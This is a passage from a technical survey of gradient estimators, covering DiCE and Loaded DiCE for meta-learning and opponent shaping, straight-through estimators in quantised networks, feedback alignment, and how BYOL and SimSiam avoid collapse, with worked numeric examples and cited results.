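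LOLA-DiCE is a new version of LOLA built with DiCE. The agent samples games against its current opponent, simulates the opponent's learning step, samples games against the updated opponent, and differentiates the result through the simulated step. The original LOLA relied on a Taylor approximation and could look only one step ahead, whereas LOLA-DiCE can look ahead any number of steps. With batches of 64, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate. The original method needed batches of about 4,000 and did not learn stably with 64. Since LOLA-DiCE also drops the Taylor approximation, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from better derivatives.

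LOLA-DiCE did not always work with small batches. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran it on the same game in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. It failed with 128 samples for the opponent's simulated step and succeeded with 1,024.

### Reducing the noise

DiCE multiplies each reward by the M of every earlier action, so its second derivative contains a product for each pair of earlier actions. These products vary widely between samples. In *Loaded DiCE*, Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) wrote that the original formulation had "unacceptable variance", which had limited the use of methods that need higher derivatives. The original DiCE baseline also did not reduce the noise in those derivatives.

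Loaded DiCE regroups the same objective around future rewards. Apart from a constant, it becomes the sum over time steps of

(M(actions up to and including t) − M(actions before t)) · Rₜ,

where Rₜ is the total reward from step t on, with later rewards discounted. The bracket evaluates to zero but has the right derivatives. A program can now replace Rₜ with a learned estimate of the advantage, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. In small random decision problems where the exact advantage was available, estimates up to the third derivative converged with far fewer samples than under DiCE.

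Farquhar and colleagues also added a parameter λ that discounts the influence of earlier actions on the higher derivatives. At λ = 1 the estimator is unbiased if the advantages are. At λ = 0 each advantage keeps only the M of its own action, much as the token-level surrogates for language models keep only the token's own ratio. The first derivative is the same for every λ. In two simulated running tasks for MAML, λ = 1 was too noisy, and in one of them the agent learned noticeably faster with a low but nonzero λ than with the alternatives. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a later version of LOLA, used Loaded DiCE in all its experiments with sampled games.

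Storchastic, the library by van Krieken and colleagues, extends the MagicBox approach to many other gradient estimators. It multiplies each baseline term by the M of the earlier draws, so that the baseline reduces noise in every term of every derivative. Their proofs also show that some estimators are correct only for the first derivative, including SPSA, which compares costs under two perturbed distributions.

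### A correct Hessian for which objective?

DiCE gives the correct Hessian of the expected reward, but that may be the wrong quantity for meta-learning. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), including three of DiCE's inventors (Foerster, Farquhar and Whiteson), argued this in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*. A real learner takes a step computed from a particular batch of samples, not from the expected gradient. Once the batch is fixed, plain automatic differentiation gives the exact derivative of that step. The parameters also affect which batch the learner draws, and a separate term, the sampling correction, accounts for this. It is the reward after the step multiplied by the gradient of the batch's log-probability.

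Suppose the two-outcome model starts at p = 0.5 and takes one step of size 2 from a single sample. Drawing A raises p to 0.731, and drawing B leaves it at 0.5. The derivative of the average result with respect to the starting logit is 0.232. If the model instead followed the expected gradient, p would rise to 0.622, and the derivative would be 0.235. The estimators, which all use the sampled step, give these averages:

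| Second derivative used | Without sampling correction | With sampling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain automatic differentiation | 0.174 | 0.232 |
| DiCE | 0.223 | 0.281 |

Plain differentiation with the correction is exact for the sampled step. DiCE's extra term is a first-order approximation of the correction, so using both counts the same influence twice. Without the correction, DiCE does better than plain differentiation in this example, though it is still biased.

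Vuorio and colleagues tested the estimators by tuning the early and late learning rates of agents on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. From nine starting settings, the corrected estimator reached the same local optimum as an unbiased numerical method, while DiCE and the uncorrected estimator drifted away from it. But the correction is noisy, and the noise grows with the learner's batch size. The unbiased estimator's variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest biased one.

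Liu and colleagues chose the other objective, in which the learner follows the expected gradient. DiCE's Hessian is correct for this objective, but the program still has to estimate the learner's step from samples. The errors in the step average to zero, but their effects on the reward do not, because the reward function is curved, so DiCE gives 0.223 in the example instead of 0.235. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on this bias that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) proves a sharper bound for its own estimator, inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a hundred times as many samples cut it a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

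The two groups disagree about which learner they are modelling, and DiCE can't resolve the disagreement. Some researchers accept a bias under either objective to reduce noise. *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does so with DiCE's Hessian, and its method beat the plain score-function estimate on every high-dimensional task tested. In a navigation task in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), however, a DiCE-based method generally did worse than the alternatives, including some that are deliberately biased.

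### Avoiding the second derivative

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid estimating these second derivatives. The simplest way is to set the Hessian to zero, as a first-order variant in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* does. MAML's gradient then becomes ∇J(θ′), which ignores how the starting point affects the learning step.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method for agents that try to influence their opponents' learning. The method adds to each action's advantage a term that combines the agent's own past advantages with the other agents' current ones, and an ordinary policy-gradient program can use the result. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) still differentiates through the opponent's update, but the update is to the opponent's beliefs,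 which have few dimensions and a known formula. LOLA is the special case in which the opponent's network parameters take the place of its beliefs.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to the first-order score-function estimator in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They train a network that tells an agent how to change its policy after each match. Differentiating through many learning steps of both players can make gradients explode, so they add random noise to the network's proposed changes, let the agent keep playing, and reinforce the changes that led to higher rewards over its lifetime. The whole learning process takes the place of the black-box reward, and the program never differentiates it. Across five games, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agent had the highest average normalised score in tournaments against established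 methods for influencing opponents.

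## Straight-through estimators as inexact descent on a real objective

The score-function estimator is unbiased even for a network that contains a hard threshold or a rounding step, but in large networks it is often too noisy to be practical. Backpropagation is much less noisy, but a step function has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, so the chain rule multiplies every gradient that passes through it by zero. The loss has a true gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient is zero for any parameter that affects the loss only through the step, so it can't be used to train those parameters.

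Many programmers work around this by giving the step a false slope. This section examines the view that such a network still has an ordinary objective, the loss that the program prints, and that training descends it inexactly. On this view, the false gradient only has to point downhill often enough to reduce the loss.

### The straight-through rule

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the simplest version in a 2012 online lecture, which was to backpropagate through a threshold as if it were the identity function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. If a is the threshold's input and h its output, gradient bypassing implements the rule as a + sg(h − a).

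Bengio and colleagues tested the straight-through estimator on a network that classified images of handwritten digits. For each image, a gating network switched on about 10% of the main network's 2,000 units, choosing each one at random with a learned probability. The straight-through version misclassified 1.39% of test images, compared with 1.89% for the score-function estimator and 1.60% for ordinary gates without a binary step. Multiplying the straight-through gradient by the slope of the probability curve gave worse results, although it might seem more faithful.

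The paper calls the estimator "clearly a biased estimator" and says that its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but not guaranteed when the gradient passes through more layers. For example, a hidden unit g, which is 0 or 1, feeds two output units, and the loss is minus the number of outputs that are on. Output A is on when 0.1g − 0.05 is positive, and output B is on when 5 − g is positive. Switching g from 0 to 1 turns A on and leaves B on, so the loss falls by 1. The straight-through rule ignores the thresholds and adds the weights, 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so it gives the loss a slope of +0.9 in g. This slope has the wrong sign, so training pushes g towards 0, where the loss is higher.

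Straight-through estimators are mainly used today in quantised networks, which store each number in a few bits to save memory and energy. In quantisation-aware training, the program keeps a full-precision "latent" copy of each weight, rounds it to the nearest level of a grid in the forward pass, and applies the updates to the latent copy. If the levels are 0.1 apart, a latent weight of 0.237 is rounded to 0.2. Small updates can add up until the latent weight passes 0.25 and is rounded to 0.3. The backward pass usually treats the rounding as having slope 1 inside the range of the grid and 0 outside it.

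Vector-quantised autoencoders, which compress images or sound into discrete codes, use the same trick. An encoder produces a vector z, the program replaces it with the nearest entry e in a learned codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the input from e. The nearest entry is a step function of z, so the program passes z + sg(e − z) to the decoder. This copies the decoder's gradient onto z but gives the codebook none. The usual loss therefore adds two terms, ‖sg(z) − e‖² to pull the entry towards the encoder's output and β‖z − sg(e)‖² to keep the encoder's output near the entry. While the choice of entry stays the same, gradient descent on these two terms is descent on ‖z − e‖² with different learning rates for e and z.

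### A threshold that never settles

Suppose h is 1 if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (h − 0.3)². The loss is 0.49 when h = 1 and 0.09 when h = 0, so any negative a minimises it. The derivative with respect to h is 2(h − 0.3), and the straight-through rule passes it to a unchanged. The resulting gradient is 1.4 when a is positive and −0.6 when a is negative, so descent pushes a towards 0 from either side.

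With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at a = 0.05, the values are

0.05, −0.09, −0.03, 0.03, −0.11, −0.05, 0.01, −0.13, −0.07, −0.01,

and then 0.05 again. In each cycle, a is positive in three steps out of ten. The proportion has to be 30%, because the upward and downward moves must balance: 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.7. The average output is therefore 0.3, exactly the target, but the average loss is 0.21, more than twice the minimum. A smaller learning rate shrinks the swings without changing the proportion.

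With one parameter, the update has a potential, a V-shaped function equal to 1.4a to the right of the threshold and −0.6a to the left, with its minimum at zero. Training minimises this potential rather than the printed loss.

The example also shows that the assurance about a single layer needs a condition. The sign of the estimated gradient is reliable if the loss only rises or only falls as h goes from 0 to 1. Here the loss falls until h = 0.3 and then rises, so whenever a is negative, the rule pushes it towards the output with the higher loss.

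The result also depends on how the programmer writes the loss. Since h is always 0 or 1, h² equals h, and we can also write the loss as 0.09 + 0.4h. Differentiating this version always gives 0.4, so a falls until it is negative and stays there, which is the correct solution. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, note that the true gradient depends only on the loss at the discrete values, while estimators of this kind also depend on the values the formula gives between them.

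### Oscillating weights in quantised networks

Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, found the same behaviour in a regression with a single quantised weight. The latent weight kept swinging across the threshold between the two levels on either side of the optimum instead of settling in the region that rounds to the best level, and the rounded weight equalled the optimum only on average over time. Lower learning rates made the swings smaller but no less frequent.

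They then trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with 3-bit weights. About 5% of the weights were still oscillating at the end of training, which did damage in two ways. First, the oscillations corrupted the running averages that the network's normalisation layers keep of their inputs for use after training. Recomputing these averages after training raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5%. ResNet18 gained almost nothing from this correction, because each of its outputs depends on many more weights and the oscillations average out.

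The other kind of damage affects whether training minimises the printed loss. Nagel and colleagues searched for the best level for each oscillating weight in the trained network, which lowered the training loss from 1.357 to 1.307 and raised accuracy to 70.1%. Straight-through training had therefore missed a setting of the same weights with a lower training loss. Freezing weights during training when they oscillated too often gave slightly higher accuracy, at 70.3%.

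A penalty that pulls each latent weight towards its nearest level reached 70.4%. The penalty is (sg(q(w)) − w)², where q(w) is the rounded weight and sg is the stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the straight-through estimator's false slope of 1 for q(w) would cancel the slope of −w, and the penalty would have no gradient.

Oscillation may also have benefits. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) traces it to the same mechanism, which drives weights towards the thresholds between levels, but argues that oscillation makes the network more robust.

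### When a false gradient goes downhill

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) gave the first proof of the inexact-descent view for a network with two trainable layers, in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*. They describe the false gradient as "generally not the gradient of any function" and ask why following it still lowers the loss.

The network multiplies its inputs by a weight vector w, applies a threshold, and combines the results with a second set of weights v. The inputs are Gaussian noise, and a network of the same form with weights w* and v* supplies the correct answers. For any single input, the loss is a step function of w, but the loss averaged over all inputs varies smoothly with the angle between w and w*, because a small turn of w changes the output for a small fraction of inputs. The averaged loss therefore has a useful true gradient,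 although averaging the gradients of the individual losses gives zero.

Yin and colleagues compared three backward rules: the identity, which has slope 1 everywhere; the ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones; and the clipped ReLU, which has slope 1 only for inputs between 0 and 1. For all three, the average false gradient for w is at most 90° from the true gradient.

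That is not enough for descent. If g is the false gradient, ∇f the true one and η the step size, a step along −g changes the loss by at most

−η g·∇f + ½Lη²‖g‖²,

where L limits how sharply the true gradient can change. The first term lowers the loss when g and ∇f agree, and the second is the cost of taking a step of finite size. Near a minimum, g·∇f shrinks to zero, so g has to shrink as well, or the second term takes over.

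With both ReLU rules, g shrinks. The loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough, and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point, provided that w stays away from zero. The identity rule fails near certain local minima, where its false gradient generally doesn't vanish. The inner product of this false gradient with the true gradient is exactly twice that of the ReLU rule, so checking that the inner product is positive doesn't reveal the problem.

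In the theory, the minima that the identity rule can't settle in are poor ones, where w points directly away from w*, so leaving them could even be an advantage. The experiments are more worrying. Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers with quantised activations, the numbers that pass between layers, while keeping the weights at full precision:

| Network and precision | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
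|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 2 bits | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |

The shallow LeNet-5 classified handwritten digits, and the deeper ResNet-20 classified small photographs. To test stability, Yin and colleagues started the 4-bit ResNet-20 from the good solutions reached with the two ReLU rules, then switched to the identity rule with a very small learning rate. The training loss and the error both rose markedly within 20 passes through the data, and further training led to a much worse solution.

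The proof covers Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and one layer of thresholds. Within those limits, it supports the view that straight-through training descends a real loss, but also shows that the wrong backward rule can lead training away from a good solution.

### A first-order approximation

The other main defence makes the threshold random. Suppose h is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the loss is still f(h) = (h − 0.3)². The expected loss is 0.09 + 0.4p, which is smooth in p and has slope f(1) − f(0) = 0.4. The straight-through rule replaces this difference with the derivative of f at the sampled h, which is 1.4 with probability p and −0.6 otherwise, for an average of 2p − 0.6.

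Approximating a difference by the slope at one end is called the forward Euler method. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that, for a choice among any number of options, the average straight-through gradient equals this first-order approximation of the true gradient. The estimator is therefore biased for the true gradient, although Gourevitch and colleagues note that the bias disappears when the loss is linear in h, as in the formula 0.09 + 0.4h.

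In the example, the straight-through gradient averages 2p − 0.6, which is the derivative of (p − 0.3)². That objective is the loss of the average output, whereas the intended objective was the average of the loss. Training with the straight-through rule therefore stops at p = 0.3, where the average output equals the target, although the expected loss is lowest at p = 0.

A better approximation averages the slopes at both ends, which gives (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, the exact answer. Liu and colleagues used this idea in their ReinMax estimator, which is exact on average for quadratic losses and needs no second derivatives. It beat earlier methods in their experiments, but *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) points out that this reduction in bias comes with much higher variance than the straight-through rule has.

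Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020) extend the defence to deep networks in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*. They add random noise before every threshold, which makes the expected loss smooth at any depth, and then derive the straight-through rule from the exact gradient by a series of linear approximations. The derivation also determines the backward slope, which has to match the noise distribution.

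The approximations are reasonable when flipping one unit barely changes the probabilities in the next layer, as in a wide layer where many units contribute to each sum. The earlier example with outputs A and B breaks this condition, because flipping g alone switched A on. The depth that Bengio and colleagues warned about is therefore dangerous mainly when single units have large effects. However, many quantised networks have no noise before their thresholds, so the loss that the program evaluates is not the smooth expected loss.

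### Why many backward rules train alike

*Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for quantised weights, a false slope does not work better when it approximates the rounding function more closely. A closer approximation should help if the false slope works because it approximates that function, and researchers have proposed many elaborate backward rules on this assumption. The paper lists 15 of them.

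Suppose a custom rule has a positive slope s(w) that repeats between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. Plain gradient descent then moves the latent weight by −η s(w) G, where G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the rounded weight. In a new coordinate M, defined by dM = α dw/s(w) for a constant α, the slope cancels and the weight moves by −αηG. This is the straight-through update with learning rate αη. The thresholds stay in place if α is chosen so that each interval between them keeps its width.

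The weight in the custom model and its counterpart in the straight-through model then cross each threshold at almost the same time. Only the rounded weights affect the loss, so the two networks make nearly the same predictions and receive nearly the same gradients throughout training. Each step introduces a mismatch proportional to η², which is much smaller than the step itself.

For this match, plain gradient descent needs its learning rate and starting weights adjusted. The Adam optimiser needs neither adjustment because it divides each weight's step by a measure of that weight's recent gradients, which largely cancels the slope. Schoenbauer and colleagues confirmed the match with 2-bit weights in a small digit classifier and in ResNet50, a much larger image classifier.

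This fits what Nagel and colleagues found, which is that weights still oscillated under two of the more elaborate rules. It is also consistent with the large differences that Yin and colleagues found, because they quantised activations. A change of coordinate can absorb the slope for a latent weight, which is a single stored number, but not for an activation, which changes with every input and whose slope scales the gradients of many weights at once. The theorems also assume that the slope never reaches zero. Many practical rules violate this assumption, but Schoenbauer and colleagues argue that the conclusion still holds for them.

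The exact shape of the false slope therefore matters little for weights, and any agreement between it and the rounding function's slope can't explain why training works. The useful information is in the derivative G, taken at the rounded weights.

### Close agreement with poor learning

Feedback alignment is a more drastic edit. It sends errors backwards through fixed random matrices instead of the forward weights that backpropagation uses, so only the output layer receives its true gradient. Such networks often learn well, even though one would expect the updates to the other layers to be at right angles to the gradient. The usual explanation is that the forward weights gradually come to resemble the random matrices, so the updates begin to point roughly downhill.

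Chu and Bacho (2024), in *Random feedback alignment algorithms to train neural networks*, tested this explanation on handwritten digits. They measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also trained networks by backpropagation with the hidden-layer gradients perturbed to set the alignment. After five updates, feedback alignment was more accurate than perturbed backpropagation with the same alignment, so something besides alignment must also have helped.

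Chu and Bacho then changed the starting weights. When the forward weights began as a scaled copy of the feedback matrices, alignment was high from the start, but the network ended up less accurate than one that began with unrelated weights. They also report, without showing the data, that some networks stay almost perfectly aligned and learn nothing.

These were single runs on one dataset, and they differed in their starting weights as well as their alignment. A network that follows its true gradient exactly can also learn badly from a poor start. The result therefore shows only that a high cosine doesn't guarantee good learning, not that alignment is harmful.

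Chu and Bacho propose that the hidden layers wander at random until they come near a point where the loss is at a local extremum and the false updates are stable. To first order, stability requires the update to have a non-negative inner product with the gradient, so alignment would be a sign that the network has found such a point, not the cause of its getting there. In an experiment that fits this account well, a solution found by feedback alignment stayed in place when they moved it into a network trained by backpropagation. When they moved a backpropagation solution into a network trained by feedback alignment, the network drifted away from it and accuracy dropped at once, much as training with the identity rule moved away from good solutions in the experiments of Yin and colleagues.

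### Editing a gradient that already works

A false gradient is easiest to justify when the true one is zero, but Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, used one in a language model whose true gradient was available. They studied softpick, a way of computing the attention weights that a model gives to earlier tokens. Standard attention gives every token some weight, whereas softpick can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero. It does this by setting the contributions of tokens with negative scores to zero in the numerator. The denominator is D⁺ + D⁻, where D⁺ and D⁻ are the total sizes of the positive and negative contributions.

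Their variant keeps the same forward pass but applies a stop-gradient to D⁻. They acknowledge that its update direction "is not the gradient of the objective it evaluates". The edited model had a slightly higher loss than ordinary softpick at 130 million parameters (2.973 against 2.965) but a lower loss at 230 million (2.857 against 2.909). At the larger size, it also retrieved a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler text every time, while ordinary softpick never did. At the smaller size, softpick did better on this task, with 99.8% against 85.6%.

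Sood and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so chance could explain the reversal. They leave open how large the bias is and why the edited update reaches a sensible solution. They also tried removing D⁻ from the forward pass while keeping it in the backward pass. That model never did better than random guessing, because some denominators were close to zero at the start of training and the gradients exploded.

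## BYOL and SimSiam as descent on a hidden objective

Straight-through training can be explained as inexact descent on the printed loss, because a lower loss usually means a better network. That explanation doesn't fit BYOL and SimSiam, two methods for learning image features without labels. Their printed loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every image, a failure called collapse, yet training avoids collapse and produces useful features. Several researchers have concluded that the updates minimise some other objective, which doesn't appear in the code.

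### Predicting one view from another

Both methods make two "views" of the same photograph by randomly cropping, flipping, blurring and changing its colours. A network turns each view into a vector, and training adjusts the network so that one view's vector predicts the other's. Ideally, the network keeps whatever these alterations leave unchanged, such as the kind of animal in the picture. But a network that outputs the same vector for every image also predicts perfectly. Earlier "contrastive" methods such as SimCLR avoid this by pushing apart the vectors of different photographs, which works best with large batches.

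Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL at DeepMind. It has an online network, which consists of an encoder and a small predictor, and a target network, which has an encoder of the same design but no predictor. Let p be the online network's prediction from the first view and z′ the target network's output for the second, both scaled to length 1. The loss is

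‖p − sg(z′)‖² = 2 − 2 cos(p, z′),

plus the same expression with the views swapped. Gradient descent changes only the online weights θ. The target weights ξ follow as a slow moving average, ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ, where τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the moving average. Their method, SimSiam, uses a single encoder for both views. The loss is −cos(p₁, sg(z₂)), averaged with its swapped version, and its lowest possible value is −1.

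BYOL grew out of an experiment in which Grill and colleagues froze a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs. They compared the two by linear evaluation, which trains a linear classifier on a frozen network's features, here to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The random network reached 1.4% accuracy, and the network trained to predict it reached 18.8%. If predicting a poor target gives a better network, that network can serve as the next target, and so on. BYOL does this continuously, and it reached 74.3%.

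### Removing one part at a time

Chen and He trained variants of SimSiam for 100 passes through ImageNet:

| Variant | Linear evaluation |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 67.7% |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| No predictor | 0.1% |
| Predictor fixed at random weights | 1.5% |
| Predictor's learning rate kept constant | 68.1% |

Random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. Without the stop-gradient, the loss fell to −1 almost at once and the outputs no longer varied between images, so the network had collapsed. Training with the fixed random predictor also failed, but there the loss stayed high. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, from the network's final layers cut accuracy to 34.6% but didn't cause collapse.

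Training fails without a predictor because the stop-gradient then only halves the step size. The loss is −½cos(z₁, sg(z₂)) − ½cos(z₂, sg(z₁)), and the gradients of its two halves add up to half the ordinary gradient of −cos(z₁, z₂). The update field therefore has a potential, equal to half the printed loss, which collapse minimises.

BYOL also needs its predictor. In runs of 300 passes, removing it cut accuracy from 72.5% to 0.2%. The moving average matters in BYOL too. Never updating the target gave the 18.8% above, and copying the online weights into the target at every step left the features almost useless. SimSiam works without a moving average, however, so one isn't necessary in general.

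*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports the same mismatch between loss and usefulness in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Without stop-gradient, training accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept shrinking. Accuracy stayed high when stop-gradient was used, although the loss levelled off at a higher value.

### Conditional variance under a perfect predictor

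Grill and colleagues proposed the conditional variance of the target z′ given the online output z as a candidate for the hidden objective. This variance measures how much z′ still varies when we know z. If the predictor is always as good as possible and we ignore the scaling to length 1, it predicts the average of z′ over all cases with the same z, and the remaining error is the conditional variance. On average, the online weights then follow the gradient of this variance. Discarding information about the image can never make z′ easier to predict, so a constant z gives the highest conditional variance.

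For example, let each image have a stable feature a, which is the same in both views, and an unstable feature b, which each view draws afresh. Both follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder outputs z = w₁a + w₂b and the target network outputs z′ = ξ₁a + ξ₂b′, where b′ is the second view's draw. The conditional variance is

ξ₂² + ξ₁² · w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²).

With a fixed target and ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 1, a constant encoder leaves a variance of 2, an encoder identical to the target leaves 1.5, and an encoder that outputs only a leaves 1. Predicting the mixed target therefore trains the encoder to drop b, which makes its output cleaner than the target's. This may be how a network could reach 18.8% by predicting one that scored 1.4%. If the target then copies the encoder, the variance falls to 0.

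The target weights have the opposite effect, since the variance is lowest when ξ₁ and ξ₂ are both zero. Suppose the two networks share their weights, as in SimSiam, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the best predictor multiplies z by 0.5, and descent moves the weights at these rates:

| Gradient flows through | Change in w₁ (stable) | Change in w₂ (unstable) |
|---|---|---|
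| the prediction only | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| the target only | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| both | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The stable feature grows with the stop-gradient on the target, but both features shrink with the full gradient. Features of real photographs all change a little between views, so in a linear model like this one the full gradient would shrink them towards zero.

The argument holds only if the predictor is close to optimal. Grill and colleagues tested this by copying the online weights into the target at every step and raising the predictor's learning rate. Accuracy was 5.5% at the usual rate, 62.8% at twice that rate and 66.6% at ten times. Computing the best linear predictor for each batch gave 52.5%. Also raising the learning rate of the layers just before the predictor undid much of the gain. Grill and colleagues suggest that the moving average mainly slows the target's changes enough for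 the predictor to stay close to optimal. Chen and He's results fit this explanation, because a predictor with fixed weights failed and one whose learning rate never fell did slightly better than the standard one.

Conditional variance doesn't depend on the scale of z, so it can't explain why the outputs stay a reasonable size. When Grill and colleagues trained without scaling the output vectors to length 1, their length grew to about 3 million, and accuracy was still 67.4%.

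### When the deleted term is zero

The conditional-variance argument takes a shortcut. A change in the encoder also changes which predictor is best, but backpropagation treats the predictor's weights as constants when it computes the encoder's gradient. Grill and colleagues justify this with the envelope theorem. Let L(θ, q) be the loss for encoder weights θ and predictor q, let q* be the best predictor for θ, and let V(θ) = L(θ, q*). By the chain rule,

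∇V = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂q)(dq*/dθ).

At a minimum over q, ∂L/∂q is zero, so the second term vanishes. A stop-gradient on q* deletes only this term and therefore returns the true gradient of V. The same argument works for a maximum.

*Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) contains a case in which the hidden-objective view is exactly right. The method trains classifiers to keep their outputs steady when the weights θ change slightly. Its penalty is the largest KL divergence between the model's outputs at θ and at θ + δ, over all changes δ of length at most ρ. For small changes, the divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, where the Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. The worst change, δ*, then has length ρ and points along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue λ, so the penalty is about ½ρ²λ.

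Its derivative has two parts. One is ½δ*ᵀ(∇F)δ*, which the program keeps. The other comes from the movement of δ* itself:

δ*ᵀF∇δ* = λδ*ᵀ∇δ* = 0.

The first equality holds because δ* is an eigenvector. The second holds because δ* always has length ρ, so any small change in it is at right angles to δ*. Detaching δ* thus gives the exact gradient of ½ρ²λ and avoids a compute-heavy second derivative. If several eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, the result is a subgradient, which takes the place of the gradient where a function has a kink.

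Real programs only approximate δ*, so the deleted term may not be zero. An error in the maximiser can affect the gradient more than the value. Suppose L = θδ − ½δ², whose maximum over δ is ½θ², at δ = θ. If the program uses δ = 0.9θ, the value is 99% of the maximum, but the stopped gradient is 0.9θ instead of θ, an error of 10%.

Kim and colleagues usually find δ* with a single step from random noise. Three steps lowered the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 3.28% to 2.99%. A more accurate gradient may be part of the reason, but the extra steps also strengthen the penalty by finding a more damaging perturbation.

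The envelope argument applies to BYOL's predictor but not to its target, because the target weights ξ don't minimise the loss. The term that the stop-gradient deletes for the target (the "target only" row of the table) is far from zero. Conditional variance is BYOL's objective only while ξ is fixed, and every update of ξ changes that objective. Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL is not gradient descent on any loss over both sets of weights jointly. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general BYOL's and SimSiam's updates are not the gradient of any smooth function.

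### Alternating between two sets of variables

Chen and He looked for the hidden objective in a problem with extra variables. Each image x gets its own vector η_x, and training minimises

L(θ, η) = E‖f(view of x; θ) − η_x‖²

over both θ and η, where f is the encoder. A program can do this by alternating, much as k-means clustering alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. While it trains θ, the vectors η_x are constants, which is why a stop-gradient appears. While it holds θ fixed, the best η_x is the average output over all views of x.

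On this account, SimSiam approximates the alternation by estimating each average from a single view and taking one gradient step before computing new targets. The predictor compensates for the single view, because the best prediction of one view's output from another's is also an average.

Two experiments support the hypothesis. In the first, Chen and He computed the targets in advance and kept them fixed for 10 steps, 100 steps or a full pass through the data. All three versions worked, and the 10-step and 100-step versions did better than SimSiam. In the second, they removed the predictor and used a moving average of each image's past outputs as its target. This reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for SimSiam without a predictor.

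Chen and He acknowledge that the hypothesis doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. A constant output minimises the new objective, as it does the printed loss, because the objective is zero when every η_x equals that constant. By the envelope argument, if η_x is the exact average, the stop-gradient returns the true gradient of the variance between views of the same image, and a constant output minimises that variance too. Carrying out the alternation more exactly therefore does not protect against collapse.

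In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether the predictor's job is to supply an average. They replaced it with an average of the current network's outputs for 10 or 25 views of each image, and the network collapsed both times. A moving average over past outputs still worked, with 46.6% accuracy. Since it includes outputs from earlier versions of the network, the benefit may come from the delay rather than the averaging.

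Zhang and colleagues also object to the predictor's position. In the alternation, the average belongs on the target side, where no gradient flows, but SimSiam's predictor is on the other side. They therefore built "Mirror SimSiam", which has the same parts and the same printed loss but stops the gradient before the predictor. The encoder then learns only through the branch that has no predictor. Mirror SimSiam collapsed to 1% accuracy, while ordinary SimSiam reached 66.6%. This agrees with the example above, where sending the gradient through the target alone shrinks both features.

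Chen and He tentatively suggested that SimSiam avoids collapse because a randomly initialised network starts with varied outputs, and alternating optimisation may not easily reach a constant output from there. But a random start can't be enough, since the variants that collapsed also had one.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by analysing the gradient. They split each output into the mean of all outputs and a remainder specific to the image. When outputs collapse, the mean dominates. In their analysis, SimSiam's predictor adds one component to the gradient that pushes outputs away from the mean and another that makes the output's dimensions less correlated. Even a predictor with a single bias layer, which only adds a learned vector, prevented collapse.

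### Implicit variance regularisation

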